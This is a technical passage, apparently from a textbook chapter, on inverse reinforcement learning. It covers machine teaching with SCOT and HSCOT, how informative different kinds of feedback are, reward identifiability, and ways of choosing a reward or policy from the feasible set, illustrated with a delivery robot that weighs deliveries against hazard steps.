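Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few demonstrations a teacher needs if the teacher already knows the reward. The target is the set of rewards under which the teacher's whole policy is optimal. Their method, SCOT, has five steps:

1. For every state s and action a, compute the feature counts μ(s, a) that result from taking a in s and following the optimal policy afterwards.
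2. For every optimal action a and alternative b, write down the half-space w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.
3. Remove the redundant half-spaces, using the linear program above on each one in turn.
4. Generate possible demonstrations from each starting state and list the half-spaces that each one provides.
5. Keep choosing the demonstration that provides the most half-spaces still missing, until none is missing.

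This turns teaching into the set-cover problem, which is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

In one example, a grid has five white or terminal cells and one grey cell, which lies on the direct route from the top right corner to the goal in the top left. At γ = 0.9, all but two half-spaces are redundant. One requires the white cells' weight to be at most zero, and the other requires the grey cell's weight to be at most 2.539 times the white weight. The factor 2.539 is 1 + γ² + γ³, which comes from comparing the direct route with the detour. A single demonstration that starts in the top right corner provides both half-spaces. Another demonstration of the same policy also shows that neither weight is positive, but it shows only that grey is no better than white, because from its starting point the agent can avoid the grey cell without taking a longer route.

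Step 5 is greedy, so it may use more demonstrations than necessary. The standard guarantee is that the number it uses to cover everything is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum, where m is the number of half-spaces. For m = 20 this factor is about 3.6. Brown and Niekum instead state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which applies to how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover.

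Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which adds whichever demonstration most reduces the estimated volume of the feasible set. On 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, SCOT took about a second and chose 17.2 state-action pairs on average. A learner taught with these pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. In its most accurate setting, the volume method took almost three hours and stopped after an average of 8.5 pairs, and the learner chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states. One cause is that the method can stop too early when two actions are equally good. If a teacher demonstrates both in the same state, the two resulting inequalities together form an equation. The feasible set then has zero volume, so the method stops, even though the set may still contain many rewards.

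A teacher who knows the reward could state it, so SCOT is mainly useful as a benchmark for learners that have to request demonstrations. Brown and Niekum tested three rules for choosing where to request one in 100 random grids. Asking where a mistake could lose the most reward came close to SCOT, while asking where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random.

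Their claim that every non-constant reward in the target set leads to optimal behaviour also needs correcting, because rewards on the boundary produce ties. At h = −2, for instance, A and C are both optimal, but a robot that picks A loses 0.1 if the true value is −1.

### Which kind of feedback narrows the set most

Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two runs, corrections of a run and emergency stops. They draw random feedback in a small grid with two features and measure what share of a disc of possible weights remains feasible. After five queries of a single kind, demonstrations leave the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. One reason is that a ten-step demonstration with four possible actions in each state gives up to 30 inequalities, while each of the other queries gives one. The ranking is based on the number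 of queries and doesn't account for how much effort each takes the person.

With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues say comparisons overtake demonstrations as the query budget grows, but they measured only up to 20 queries. Demonstrations were still ahead on average over that range, with comparisons close behind from about 15 queries.

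The proof that comparisons are the most informative kind of feedback in the limit treats the other kinds as comparisons of two runs. A demonstration implies that one run is at least as good as the alternatives, a correction implies that the new run is better than the old one, and a stop implies that halting is better than going on. A person who compares all possible runs therefore provides every constraint that the other kinds provide.

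The argument needs an assumption that the propositions do not state. An appendix assumes that some comparison is not implied by the other kind of feedback, and this makes the set for comparisons strictly smaller. The definition of the comparison set also leaves out ties. If the true h is −2, A and C are equally good, and an operator who demonstrates both shows that h is exactly −2, whereas comparisons of A to D that record only strict preferences leave every h ≤ −1 possible.

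Random outcomes cause a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that a demonstration is a run at least as good as every other run. In the earlier example, where a person with h = −3 compares single runs of A and D, the most informative pair gives h ≤ −0.5. If every possible run has at most one delivery and either zero or two hazard steps, further comparisons between runs cannot lower this limit. An operator with the same reward follows A, and the inequality against C alone gives h ≤ −2. The demonstrated policy therefore leaves a smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited comparisons of single runs. Comparing policies instead of runs restores the ranking, because "A over C" is then one of the comparisons.

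In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) similarly find that error-free comparisons of runs reveal only how the runs rank, which may not be enough to find the best policy when transitions are random.

The result for emergency stops also requires that the robot has an action that keeps it in place, because a stopped run is modeled as staying in its last state. Without such an action, the stopped run is not among the possible runs being compared, and the proof does not apply.

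### Choosing environments before feedback

Evidence from one environment may leave open a question that another environment answers easily. Larian and colleagues therefore extend set-cover teaching to several environments that share one reward. Their method, HSCOT, first lists all the constraints that any feedback in the training environments could provide. It then works in two stages:

1. Choose the environment that can provide the most constraints still missing, and repeat until the chosen environments can provide all of them.
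2. Within these environments, choose individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way.

They tested HSCOT in two domains with deterministic transitions, a 6 × 6 grid and LavaMiniGrid, in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Each domain had 50 environments. They held out 10 of these for testing and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. A baseline used the same number of queries but drew them at random across environments.

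In the grid domain, the rewards learned with HSCOT led to zero regret on the held-out environments for all four kinds of feedback, meaning that the resulting policies did as well as the optimal ones. In LavaMiniGrid the average regret was close to zero. The baseline did worse in every case. HSCOT also used slightly fewer environments than the baseline, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations in the grid domain and 12 instead of 15 for stops in LavaMiniGrid. For corrections in LavaMiniGrid the numbers were almost equal, 6.9 and 7.0. The experiment doesn't include a version that chooses only the environments or only the feedback, so we can't tell which stage accounts for most of the improvement.

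HSCOT also covered the entire list of constraints, while the baseline covered a small part of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list leaves out duplicates but keeps constraints that others imply. For example, if the true h is −1.2, the six comparisons among A to D give six different constraints, but "C over A" and "A over D" imply the other four, so covering a third of the list is enough. Full coverage also does not guarantee a good reward. On 50 LavaMiniGrid maps, HSCOT's average regret was zero with comparisons, corrections or demonstrations but 0.188 with stops.

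When the queries were random, however, stops worked better than comparisons in LavaMiniGrid. Stepping on lava has a weight of −8, far larger in magnitude than the other weights, and people stop a run just before the agent steps on lava. Two randomly chosen runs rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so most comparisons provide no information about the lava weight. The general ranking of feedback types is therefore unreliable when one type happens to focus on the most important feature.

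All of these results assume error-free feedback, and HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the reward and the dynamics of every training environment. A learner who doesn't know the reward can use possible rewards instead. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several rewards from the learner's current beliefs, finds the best run for each, and asks the person to compare the pair of runs that should be most informative. An outer search changes the environment to make the comparison even more informative.

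Suppose the samples for the robot example are h = −0.7 and h = −1.9. Among policies A to D, C is best under both values, so there is nothing to compare. If we open E's route, E is best at −0.7 and C is best at −1.9, and we can learn whether h is above or below −1.5 by asking which of the two is better. In simulations and a user study, CRED learned more accurate rewards than earlier methods from the same number of questions.

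A similar approach works when the safety boundary is unknown. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose start and goal positions so that the demonstrator's best route touches the part of the boundary that is most uncertain. This located the boundary more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

### Building questions that cut through the middle

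Instead of choosing among existing runs, we can construct the comparison we want. Shi and Knox keep a polytope of possible weights, which is a bounded region with flat sides, and repeat four steps:

1. Compute a central point of the polytope.
2. Choose a plane that passes through this point and the origin.
3. Invent two outcomes whose difference in features is perpendicular to the plane.
4. Ask which outcome is better and keep the part of the polytope that fits the answer.

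For the robot, the interval from −2 to −0.6 has midpoint −1.3. A suitable question is whether 0.86 deliveries with 0.2 hazard steps are better than 0.6 deliveries with none, because the two outcomes tie at h = −1.3. Each answer halves the interval, so eight answers reduce its length from 1.4 to less than 0.01.

More weights require more questions. Making a region ten times narrower in each of n directions reduces its volume by a factor of 10ⁿ, which takes about 3.3n halvings. Shi and Knox use this reasoning to give a query count proportional to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. They report no experiments.

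But a small volume does not guarantee a small error. If we halve a square with sides of length 1 ten times, always cutting in the same direction, the remaining strip is about 0.001 wide but still 1 long. Shi and Knox specify the point that each cut goes through but give no rule for its direction. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the same centre methods and states that it gives no upper limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given error in the weights. One can only measure the remaining region after the questions have been answered.

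The method therefore uses cuts to shrink the region quickly, then switches to a slower procedure that is certain to finish. This procedure eliminates candidates from a finite list, and its expected number of questions grows roughly with n² (log(1/ε))². Any method needs at least a number of questions proportional to n log(1/ε). In the study, people compared the overall results of heart-transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, and answered about 40 questions each.

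Shi and Knox point out that their constraints can never conflict, because each question has admissible rewards on both sides. As a result, a wrong answer goes undetected. Suppose a person with h = −1.2 answers the question above incorrectly, which leaves −2 ≤ h ≤ −1.3. If every later answer is correct, the interval shrinks toward −1.3 and no conflict appears. Asking an occasional redundant question can expose a wrong answer by producing a conflict.

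People are also likely to make mistakes when answering a question that cuts through the middle, since it often compares outcomes of nearly equal value. In the example, the two outcomes differ by only 0.02 for this person. Because the outcomes are hypothetical, we can make the difference ten times larger without moving the cut, which makes a mistake much less likely. Zilberstein and colleagues instead allow for mistakes by loosening each inequality by a fixed amount δ.

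### What unlimited evidence leaves open

Some reward functions imply the same answer to every possible question, so no choice of questions can separate them. The simplest example is scale, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change any comparison. Choice probabilities can determine the scale, but only if we know β.

Another example is potential-based shaping, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* introduced in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

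r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the run never ends, or ends in a state with zero potential, the total change is −Φ(s₀). When two policies start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states, their returns change by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the shaping.

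Suppose a ramp has a potential of 5, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Driving onto the ramp then adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. If the robot leaves one step later, discounting reduces the 5 to 4.5, and the two amounts cancel.

A constant reward is also shaping, with the same potential everywhere. Changing v while keeping g fixed in the earlier formula for the rewards that fit a demonstration is shaping too. In the grid with 400 cells and five actions, shaping has one free number for each cell, so even unlimited policy comparisons leave 400 of the reward's 2,000 dimensions undetermined, in addition to its scale. A reward with few features usually avoids this problem. The robot's two weights cannot represent any shaping, because A, B and C differ in both features and in different proportions.

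Skalse and colleagues work out what different kinds of evidence cannot determine about the reward, even with unlimited data. The table leaves out transitions that never occur, and changes to the rewards for individual next states that keep each action's average reward the same. The last two rows assume that β is known.

| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Scale, shaping, and how much each other action loses |
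| Preferences between lotteries over runs | Scale, and shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Choice probabilities for whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Choice probabilities for pieces of runs | Nothing |

Comparing pieces of runs reveals more than comparing whole runs because a piece can end before the potentials cancel. This works only if people judge each piece by the reward within it, not by how good a position it leaves the robot in.

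Rescaling or shaping the reward does no harm while the robot stays in the same environment, but a shaped reward stored as one number per state and action can fail elsewhere. In the ramp example, "turn left in the yard" earns an extra 4.5 because it leads onto the ramp. At a site where a wall blocks the turn, the robot stays in the yard and can collect the 4.5 at every step. The 1999 paper's formula avoids this because it bases the bonus on the state the robot actually reaches.

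When rewards depend on the next state, different rewards can give a policy the same expected return. For example, if an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, rewards of 10 and −10 have the same average as two rewards of 0. But at a site where the action always leads to the first place, the reward is 10 in one case and 0 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of evidence, this ambiguity leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transitions change.

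An environment may also not vary a feature. Suppose every route at some site takes 0.2 hazard steps. Comparisons there depend only on deliveries, so they fit any value of h, but at the original site, which of A, B or C is best depends on h. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a direction in the space of weights is perpendicular to every difference in counts that one environment can produce, moving the true weights any distance in that direction changes no answers there. If a second environment does produce differences in that direction, a large enough move reverses some comparison in the second environment.

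Demonstrations can leave the reward weights uncertain even when an environment varies every feature. Larian and colleagues computed the set of weights consistent with all optimal demonstrations in each of 200 small grids with two features. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger set. More demonstrations in the same layout would not have narrowed the set, because the calculation already included every optimal one.

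## Choosing a reward from the set and acting on it

Suppose the evidence leaves −2 ≤ h ≤ −1, as it did when we read the safety officer's label on D as a preference, and E's route has now opened. At h = −1, E is the best policy, with a return of 0.75 against 0.7 for C. At h = −2, A and C tie at 0.6, and E returns 0.55. The robot's choice of policy therefore depends on how we pick one reward from the set, or on how we choose a policy without picking a single reward.

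### The trouble with an arbitrary admissible reward

Lazzati and Metelli point out in their paper on robustness that most reward-learning methods take whichever admissible reward their optimiser outputs and plan as if it were the true one. If each state-action pair has its own reward, the optimiser may output a constant reward, under which all policies tie, so the planner may choose B. If h is really −2, B's return is −0.1, 0.7 less than the best policy's.

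Planning with an arbitrary reward from the set can produce a bad policy even when the evidence is good enough to choose well. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which we know only that a certain policy is optimal. The robot should follow that policy, since it is optimal under every admissible reward. But a constant reward is also admissible, and it makes every policy optimal. A planner that uses it may therefore choose a policy that earns nothing under the true reward, while the known policy earns the maximum at every step.

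Fixing the delivery weight at 1 rules out the constant reward, but A and C still tie at h = −2. When E's route is open, a planner that breaks this tie by picking A loses 0.15 if the true value of h is −1.

### Four selection rules

The table shows four rules applied to the judgements "C over A" and "A over D". As before, x_i is the difference in counts for judgement i. The rule that uses a baseline also needs a demonstrator, which here is an operator who follows C. The table shows this rule with two baselines.

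| Rule | Formula | Chosen h | Best policy at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | maximise the smallest w · x_i | −1.33 | E |
| Largest gap to a parked robot | maximise w · (μ(C) − μ(parked)) | −1 | E |
| Largest gap to B | maximise w · (μ(C) − μ(B)) | −2 | A and C tie |
| Analytic centre | maximise the sum of log(w · x_i) | −1.5 | C and E tie |
| Centroid | average all admissible w | −1.5 | C and E tie |

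The largest-margin rule favours a reward that satisfies every judgement by a clear margin, so a small error in the counts is unlikely to make the reward violate one. But the margins depend on how we record the counts. If the analyst had entered totals over ten runs for A and D instead of averages per run, the margin of "A over D" would be ten times larger at every h. The rule would then choose h ≈ −1.05, although nobody had provided any new information.

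Kim and colleagues (2026) choose a reward using the gap between the demonstrators and a poor baseline as the objective. This rules out the constant reward, as long as some admissible reward separates the demonstrators from the baseline. The pretrained model is a natural baseline for language models, and Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy when there is no obvious candidate.

However, the gap is linear in the reward, so a corner of the feasible set always achieves the maximum, and the baseline determines which corner. If the baseline is a parked robot, which makes no deliveries, the gap is 0.8 + 0.1h and the rule chooses the mildest admissible penalty. If the baseline is Policy B, which makes many deliveries but spends more time in the hazardous area, the gap is −0.1 − 0.4h and the rule chooses the harshest. If the baseline makes no deliveries and spends 0.1 steps in the hazardous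 area, the gap is 0.8 for every h, so all admissible penalties tie.

The analytic centre, which Shi and Knox use to place their next question, can also serve as the final reward. It maximises the product of the margins, so multiplying one of them by ten doesn't move it. But every inequality affects its position, including redundant ones. If we add "A over B", which gives h ≤ −0.6 and excludes nothing new, the centre moves from −1.5 to about −1.62, and C becomes better than E. Entering "A over D" twice moves it to −1.67. We can avoid this by first removing redundant inequalities with the linear program from the previous section. The volumetric centre, which Shi and Knox also describe, is less sensitive to distant inequalities. Adding "A over B" moves it only to about −1.51.

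Redundant and repeated judgements don't affect the centroid, because they don't change the shape of the set. The choice of units does affect it. If we fix the weight on hazard steps at −1 instead of fixing the delivery weight, a delivery is worth between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, which corresponds to h = −1.33, so E is now better than C. Both calculations average over the same set of preferences, and neither choice of units is more correct.

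### Reward centroids from a demonstration

Using the centroid has a justification in terms of the loss we should expect. For a reward r and a policy π with occupancy measure d(π), the loss is the best possible return under r minus r · d(π). If we average this over the admissible rewards, we get

average loss of π = average best return − r̄ · d(π),

where r̄ is the average reward. The first term is the same for every policy. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the one that is optimal under r̄. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove this for any weighting of the admissible rewards, which includes a Bayesian prior.

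They also show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally does not treat policies equally, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others. This also happens in the robot example. If h is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 0, then among the first four policies, C has a 58% chance of being best, A has 33% and B has 8%, while D is never best.

To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value function and the losses from wrong actions instead of limiting the reward itself. In the earlier formula for the rewards that fit a demonstration, these are v and g. They let v vary symmetrically around zero, so its average is zero and only the term −g(s, a) remains. For the expert's own actions, g is zero. For the other actions in the same states, g varies between zero and a fixed limit, so its average is half that limit. After rescaling, the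 centroid is

- 1 for the action the expert takes in a visited state;
- 0 for every other action in a visited state;
- 1/n for every action in an unvisited state, where n is the number of actions.

The last value arises because each of the n actions is equally likely to be the best one in a state the expert never reached. For experts who choose at random but favour better actions, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, or of that probability divided by the probability of the most likely action. Both formulas hold only if the expert visits every state.

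The centroid is easy to estimate because we only have to see what the expert does in each state they visit. Suppose an expert visits 20 states and reaches the rarest of them in one run out of ten. By the paper's bound, 60 recorded runs give at least a 95% chance of finding the centroid exactly.

But the centroid mostly rewards the robot for repeating the expert's actions. In one simulation, the expert moves right for a few steps on a 10 × 10 grid and then stops. In the test grid, all the direction keys are reversed. The optimal policy under the centroid closely resembles one that matches the expert's state-action visits as well as the new grid allows. If a delivery robot's operator turned left in the yard to avoid a hazard, the centroid still rewards turning left at a site where this leads into one. A reward with few features avoids the problem, because stepping into a hazard has the same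 weight at both sites.

### Estimating a difference with the smallest worst-case error

The robustness paper by Lazzati and Metelli starts from the decision we need to make. Let L(r, x) be the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. Their rule is to choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss,

minimise over x the maximum of L(r, x) over all admissible r.

The decision could be a policy, a reward or a number. In the simplest case, we estimate how much better one policy is than another. The loss is the distance between our estimate x and the true difference in returns.

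Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences that any admissible reward gives. If we estimate x, the true difference could be as high as M or as low as m, so the worst-case error is the larger of M − x and x − m. These two numbers always add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least half of that. They are equal when

x = (m + M) / 2,

so the midpoint is the best estimate, and its guaranteed error is (M − m) / 2.

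In the robot example, the difference between C and E is −0.15 − 0.1h, which lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The best estimate is the midpoint, zero, which is off by at most 0.05. The evidence therefore doesn't show which of these two policies is better, though it does show that A is better than B by between 0.2 and 0.7. An analyst who picks h = −1 would report that E is better than C by 0.05. If the true value of h is −2, C is better by 0.05, so the analyst's error is 0.1, twice the maximum error of the midpoint estimate.

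The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the constraints. Suppose the officer's label on D referred to a budget, so that h ≤ −1 does not follow. If we replace this constraint with "C over B", which gives h ≤ −0.25, the difference between C and E lies between −0.125 and 0.05, and the guaranteed error rises to 0.0875. If the true h is −0.5, the difference is −0.1, which is outside the narrower range we had before. Lazzati and Metelli describe this as a general trade-off. A stronger assumption about the feedback reduces the error we can calculate, but it can increase the error from the assumption being wrong, which we cannot calculate.

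### How Rob-ReL computes the range

Rob-ReL is Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for finding m and M from recorded data. It accepts comparisons of single runs, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations with declared suboptimality bounds. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how often each policy visits each state-action pair at each step, using recorded runs.
2. Explore each environment in which somebody gave a demonstration, and estimate its transition probabilities. Comparisons do not need this step.
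3. Search for the admissible reward that gives the smallest difference in returns.
4. Search in the same way for the one that gives the largest difference.
5. Report the midpoint and half the range.

Each search gives every constraint a multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it. In every iteration, the algorithm adjusts the reward to lower (or raise) the difference, taking these penalties into account. It then increases the multiplier of each violated constraint and reduces the others, but never below zero. After each adjustment, it moves any reward outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. The result is the average of the rewards over all iterations. For small problems with known transitions, we could instead find the smallest and largest differences exactly with two linear programs, using the value-function inequalities from the section on demonstrations.

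With enough data and iterations, the true error exceeds the guaranteed error by at most a chosen ε, with high probability. The proof requires strict feasibility (Slater's condition), meaning that some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin of at least ξ > 0. In the robot example, h = −1.33 satisfies both judgements by 0.067, so the condition holds. Without a margin, a tiny error in the estimated counts could make the constraints contradict each other. The number of runs in the guarantee grows as 1/ξ², so halving the margin quadruples it.

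This condition cannot hold if we declare a bound of zero on the demonstrator's shortfall, because the shortfall is never negative and so no reward can satisfy the bound with a margin. To use the theorem, we have to declare a small positive bound even if we believe the demonstrator is exactly optimal. The margin cannot exceed that bound, so lowering the bound from 0.1 to 0.01 can multiply the required number of runs by 100.

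Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated three-lane road. Each state contains a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, and a run lasts five steps. A person called Alice values the three objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, where the true difference is 0.39. The algorithm does not know Alice's values, but receives six randomly generated pieces of feedback that agree with them: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of single runs.

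After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL finds that the difference lies between −0.62 and 1.02. It therefore estimates 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The actual error is 0.19. If we used an arbitrary admissible reward instead, the error could be as large as 1.64, but only if our reward were at one end of the range and Alice's at the other. Given Alice's actual values, the error from an arbitrary admissible reward is at most 1.01.

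The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used exact visit counts and transition probabilities, so it tests the search for m and M but not the effect of limited data.

### Choosing a policy when the evidence does not rank them

The robot still has to follow some policy. If we choose it by the worst-case rule, the loss is how far the policy's return falls short of the best return. This shortfall is a convex function of h, so its maximum is at one end of the interval, and we only need to check h = −2 and h = −1.

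| Policy | Shortfall at h = −2 | Shortfall at h = −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C or E by coin toss | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The coin toss halves the worst-case expected loss. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which studies how to choose treatments from imperfect data, describes the same rule for two options. We choose the better option if the difference between them can only have one sign, and we randomise if the range of possible differences includes zero. To balance the two possible losses, we choose the first option with probability M / (M − m), where M and m are the largest and smallest possible values of the first option minus the second. This probability is one half for C and E. If we can't randomise, we choose the first option when the midpoint of the range is positive. For Alice,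 the midpoint is 0.2, so we choose the policy that steers right, which she does prefer.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that when the transition probabilities are known, the robot can randomise separately in each state and achieve the same expected returns as it would by tossing a coin once and remembering the result for the whole run.

Minimising the worst-case shortfall is much harder with many weights, because the feasible set can have a huge number of corners and we may have to check all of them. A common alternative is to maximise the smallest return. Grand-Clément explains that this problem can be solved efficiently when the admissible rewards form a polyhedron and the transitions are known, although the best policy may again have to randomise. If the transitions are also uncertain and rewards depend on the next state, even finding the worst-case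 return of a single policy can be NP-hard.

Maximising the smallest return can lead to a different decision. Every policy that enters the hazardous area has its lowest return at h = −2, so this rule is equivalent to assuming h = −2 and selects A or C. The 0.15 that A would lose at h = −1 does not affect the choice, but the zero point of each reward does. Subtracting a constant from one admissible reward does not change which policy is best under it, but can make that reward the worst case for every policy. Shortfalls are unaffected because the constant cancels.

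### Why the best reward may be outside the set

Sometimes somebody else will do the planning, so we have to give them a reward. The worst-case rule can then recommend a reward that we know is wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli show this with three actions and two candidate rewards. The first candidate gives the actions 1, 0 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A planner that uses either candidate chooses an action that loses 1 if the other candidate is correct. A planner given a reward that makes the third action best would lose only 0.5 in either case, but neither candidate does this. Adding their mixtures to the set does not help, because every mixture gives the first or second action at least 0.5, and the third action always gets 0.5.

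Adding a policy G with 0.87 deliveries and 0.15 hazard steps to the robot example creates a similar case. G's shortfall is 0.03 at both ends of the interval, so it is safer than C or E alone. But no h makes G the best policy, because the coin toss between C and E averages slightly more deliveries for the same number of hazard steps. A method that selects h and then plans will therefore never choose G.

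The same can happen when the aim is to be as close as possible to the true reward. Suppose the admissible rewards are (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their mixtures, and the error is the largest difference in any component. Each component is −1 in one of these four rewards and 1 in the others, so only (0, 0, 0) is within 1 of all four. But (0, 0, 0) is not in the set, because the components of every admissible reward add up to at least 1.

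If the loss behaves like a distance, choosing the reward that minimizes the maximum loss can at most halve that maximum compared with an arbitrary choice from the set. This is because, if the two admissible rewards that are furthest apart are a distance D from each other, any reward must be at least D/2 from one of them. The loss from planning with the wrong reward does not behave like a distance, so the improvement can be much larger. In the earlier example where we know one optimal policy, the maximum loss falls from the largest possible value to zero.

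### Averaging instead of guarding against the worst case

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each admissible reward is. Suppose experience at similar sites suggests that h is −1 with a probability of 90% and −2 with a probability of 10%. At the average of −1.1, E returns 0.73 and C returns 0.69, so choosing E over C gains 0.04 on average. The worst-case rule still requires a coin toss between them, which loses half of this gain.

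Averaging is also less sensitive to mistakes in the evidence. The worst case depends on the ends of the feasible set, and a single judgement can determine where an end is. If that judgement is mistaken, the worst-case rule guards against the wrong rewards. A Bayesian method can instead assign a probability to each possible choice, so one mistake does not exclude the true reward. Averaging is also easier to compute, since we only have to plan with the average reward.

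Averaging requires a prior, which is difficult to find. Lazzati and Metelli chose the worst-case rule in their robustness paper because they assume that we know the feasible set but nothing about which rewards in it are more likely. In their centroid paper from the same year, they call worst-case methods potentially too conservative and present averaging as a compromise. But a uniform prior is still a choice, because the result can depend on which quantity it is uniform over. In the robot example, policies C and E tie if the prior is uniform over h, but E wins if it is uniform over the value of a delivery.

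Choosing by the average h can also lead to a large loss. Without the judgement "C over A", values of h far below −2 are admissible. If h is −1 with a probability of 95% and −5 with a probability of 5%, the average is −1.2, so by this rule the robot should follow E. But if h is actually −5, E returns −0.05 and A returns 0.6. The person's h does not change from run to run, so the robot would get 0.65 less than with A every time until somebody corrects it.

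Lazzati and Metelli mention a 2020 method by Brown, Niekum and Petrik that generalises the average to risk measures, which can give more weight to bad outcomes. In this example, such a method could choose A or C even though E is better on average.

I would use an average when the prior comes from real experience and the possible losses are tolerable. Otherwise, I would use the worst-case rule.

### A penalty or a separate limit

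A hazard limit can settle the choice between C and E without more evidence about h. If the robot may average at most 0.1 hazard steps per run, E is over the limit. Of the remaining policies, C is at least as good as A for every h ≥ −2, so the robot should follow C. No mixture within the limit makes as many deliveries as C. A limit of 0.15 would also exclude E, but it would allow the coin toss between C and E, which averages exactly 0.15. If even an occasional run with E is unacceptable, the limit has to apply to each policy the robot might follow, or to each run.

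The officer's label on D can support either the penalty h ≤ −1 or a budget below 0.2, but we should not use it for both. The penalty does not determine whether to choose C or E, whereas the budget excludes E. Since we do not know the exact budget, the cautious choice is to plan with 0.1, the highest level the officer has approved.

A separate limit is better if no number of deliveries should outweigh the requirement. It also protects against errors in the learned reward. If the analyst wrongly infers h = −0.1 while E's route is still closed, a robot without a limit follows B and spends 0.5 steps in the hazardous area. With a limit of 0.1, it still follows C.

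This protection matters most when conditions change. With a penalty of h = −1.3, the robot follows C while E's route is closed. Once the route opens, E is slightly better under the same penalty, so the robot switches to E and its exposure to hazards doubles, although nobody has changed its reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise argue that a reward can include a penalty for unsafe behaviour, but that transferring rewards to new tasks efficiently requires treating safety explicitly.

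These arguments apply most clearly to stated limits. A learned limit may also fail to transfer, because it depends on how the demonstrating robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) suggests learning a limit from each of several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of these limits exclude.

Including safety in the reward as a penalty makes sense when the person weighs hazards against deliveries, for example if a hazard step only means extra wear on the wheels. A penalty also distinguishes between policies that meet the limit. With a limit of 0.2 and a reward for deliveries alone, C and D are equally good, although D spends twice as long in the hazardous area. If every route at a new site takes at least 0.3 hazard steps, none meets a limit of 0.2, but a penalty still identifies the least bad route. The person in charge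 should decide whether the robot takes that route or stays parked.

We can also combine a limit and a penalty, using the limit to rule out what is unacceptable and the penalty to handle the remaining trade-offs. This works with an average reward too, because the earlier derivation still holds if we consider only the policies within the limit. With the 90% and 10% probabilities above, the average h is −1.1, and the robot would choose E without a limit. With a limit of 0.1 hazard steps, it chooses C instead, whose return is 0.04 lower on average.
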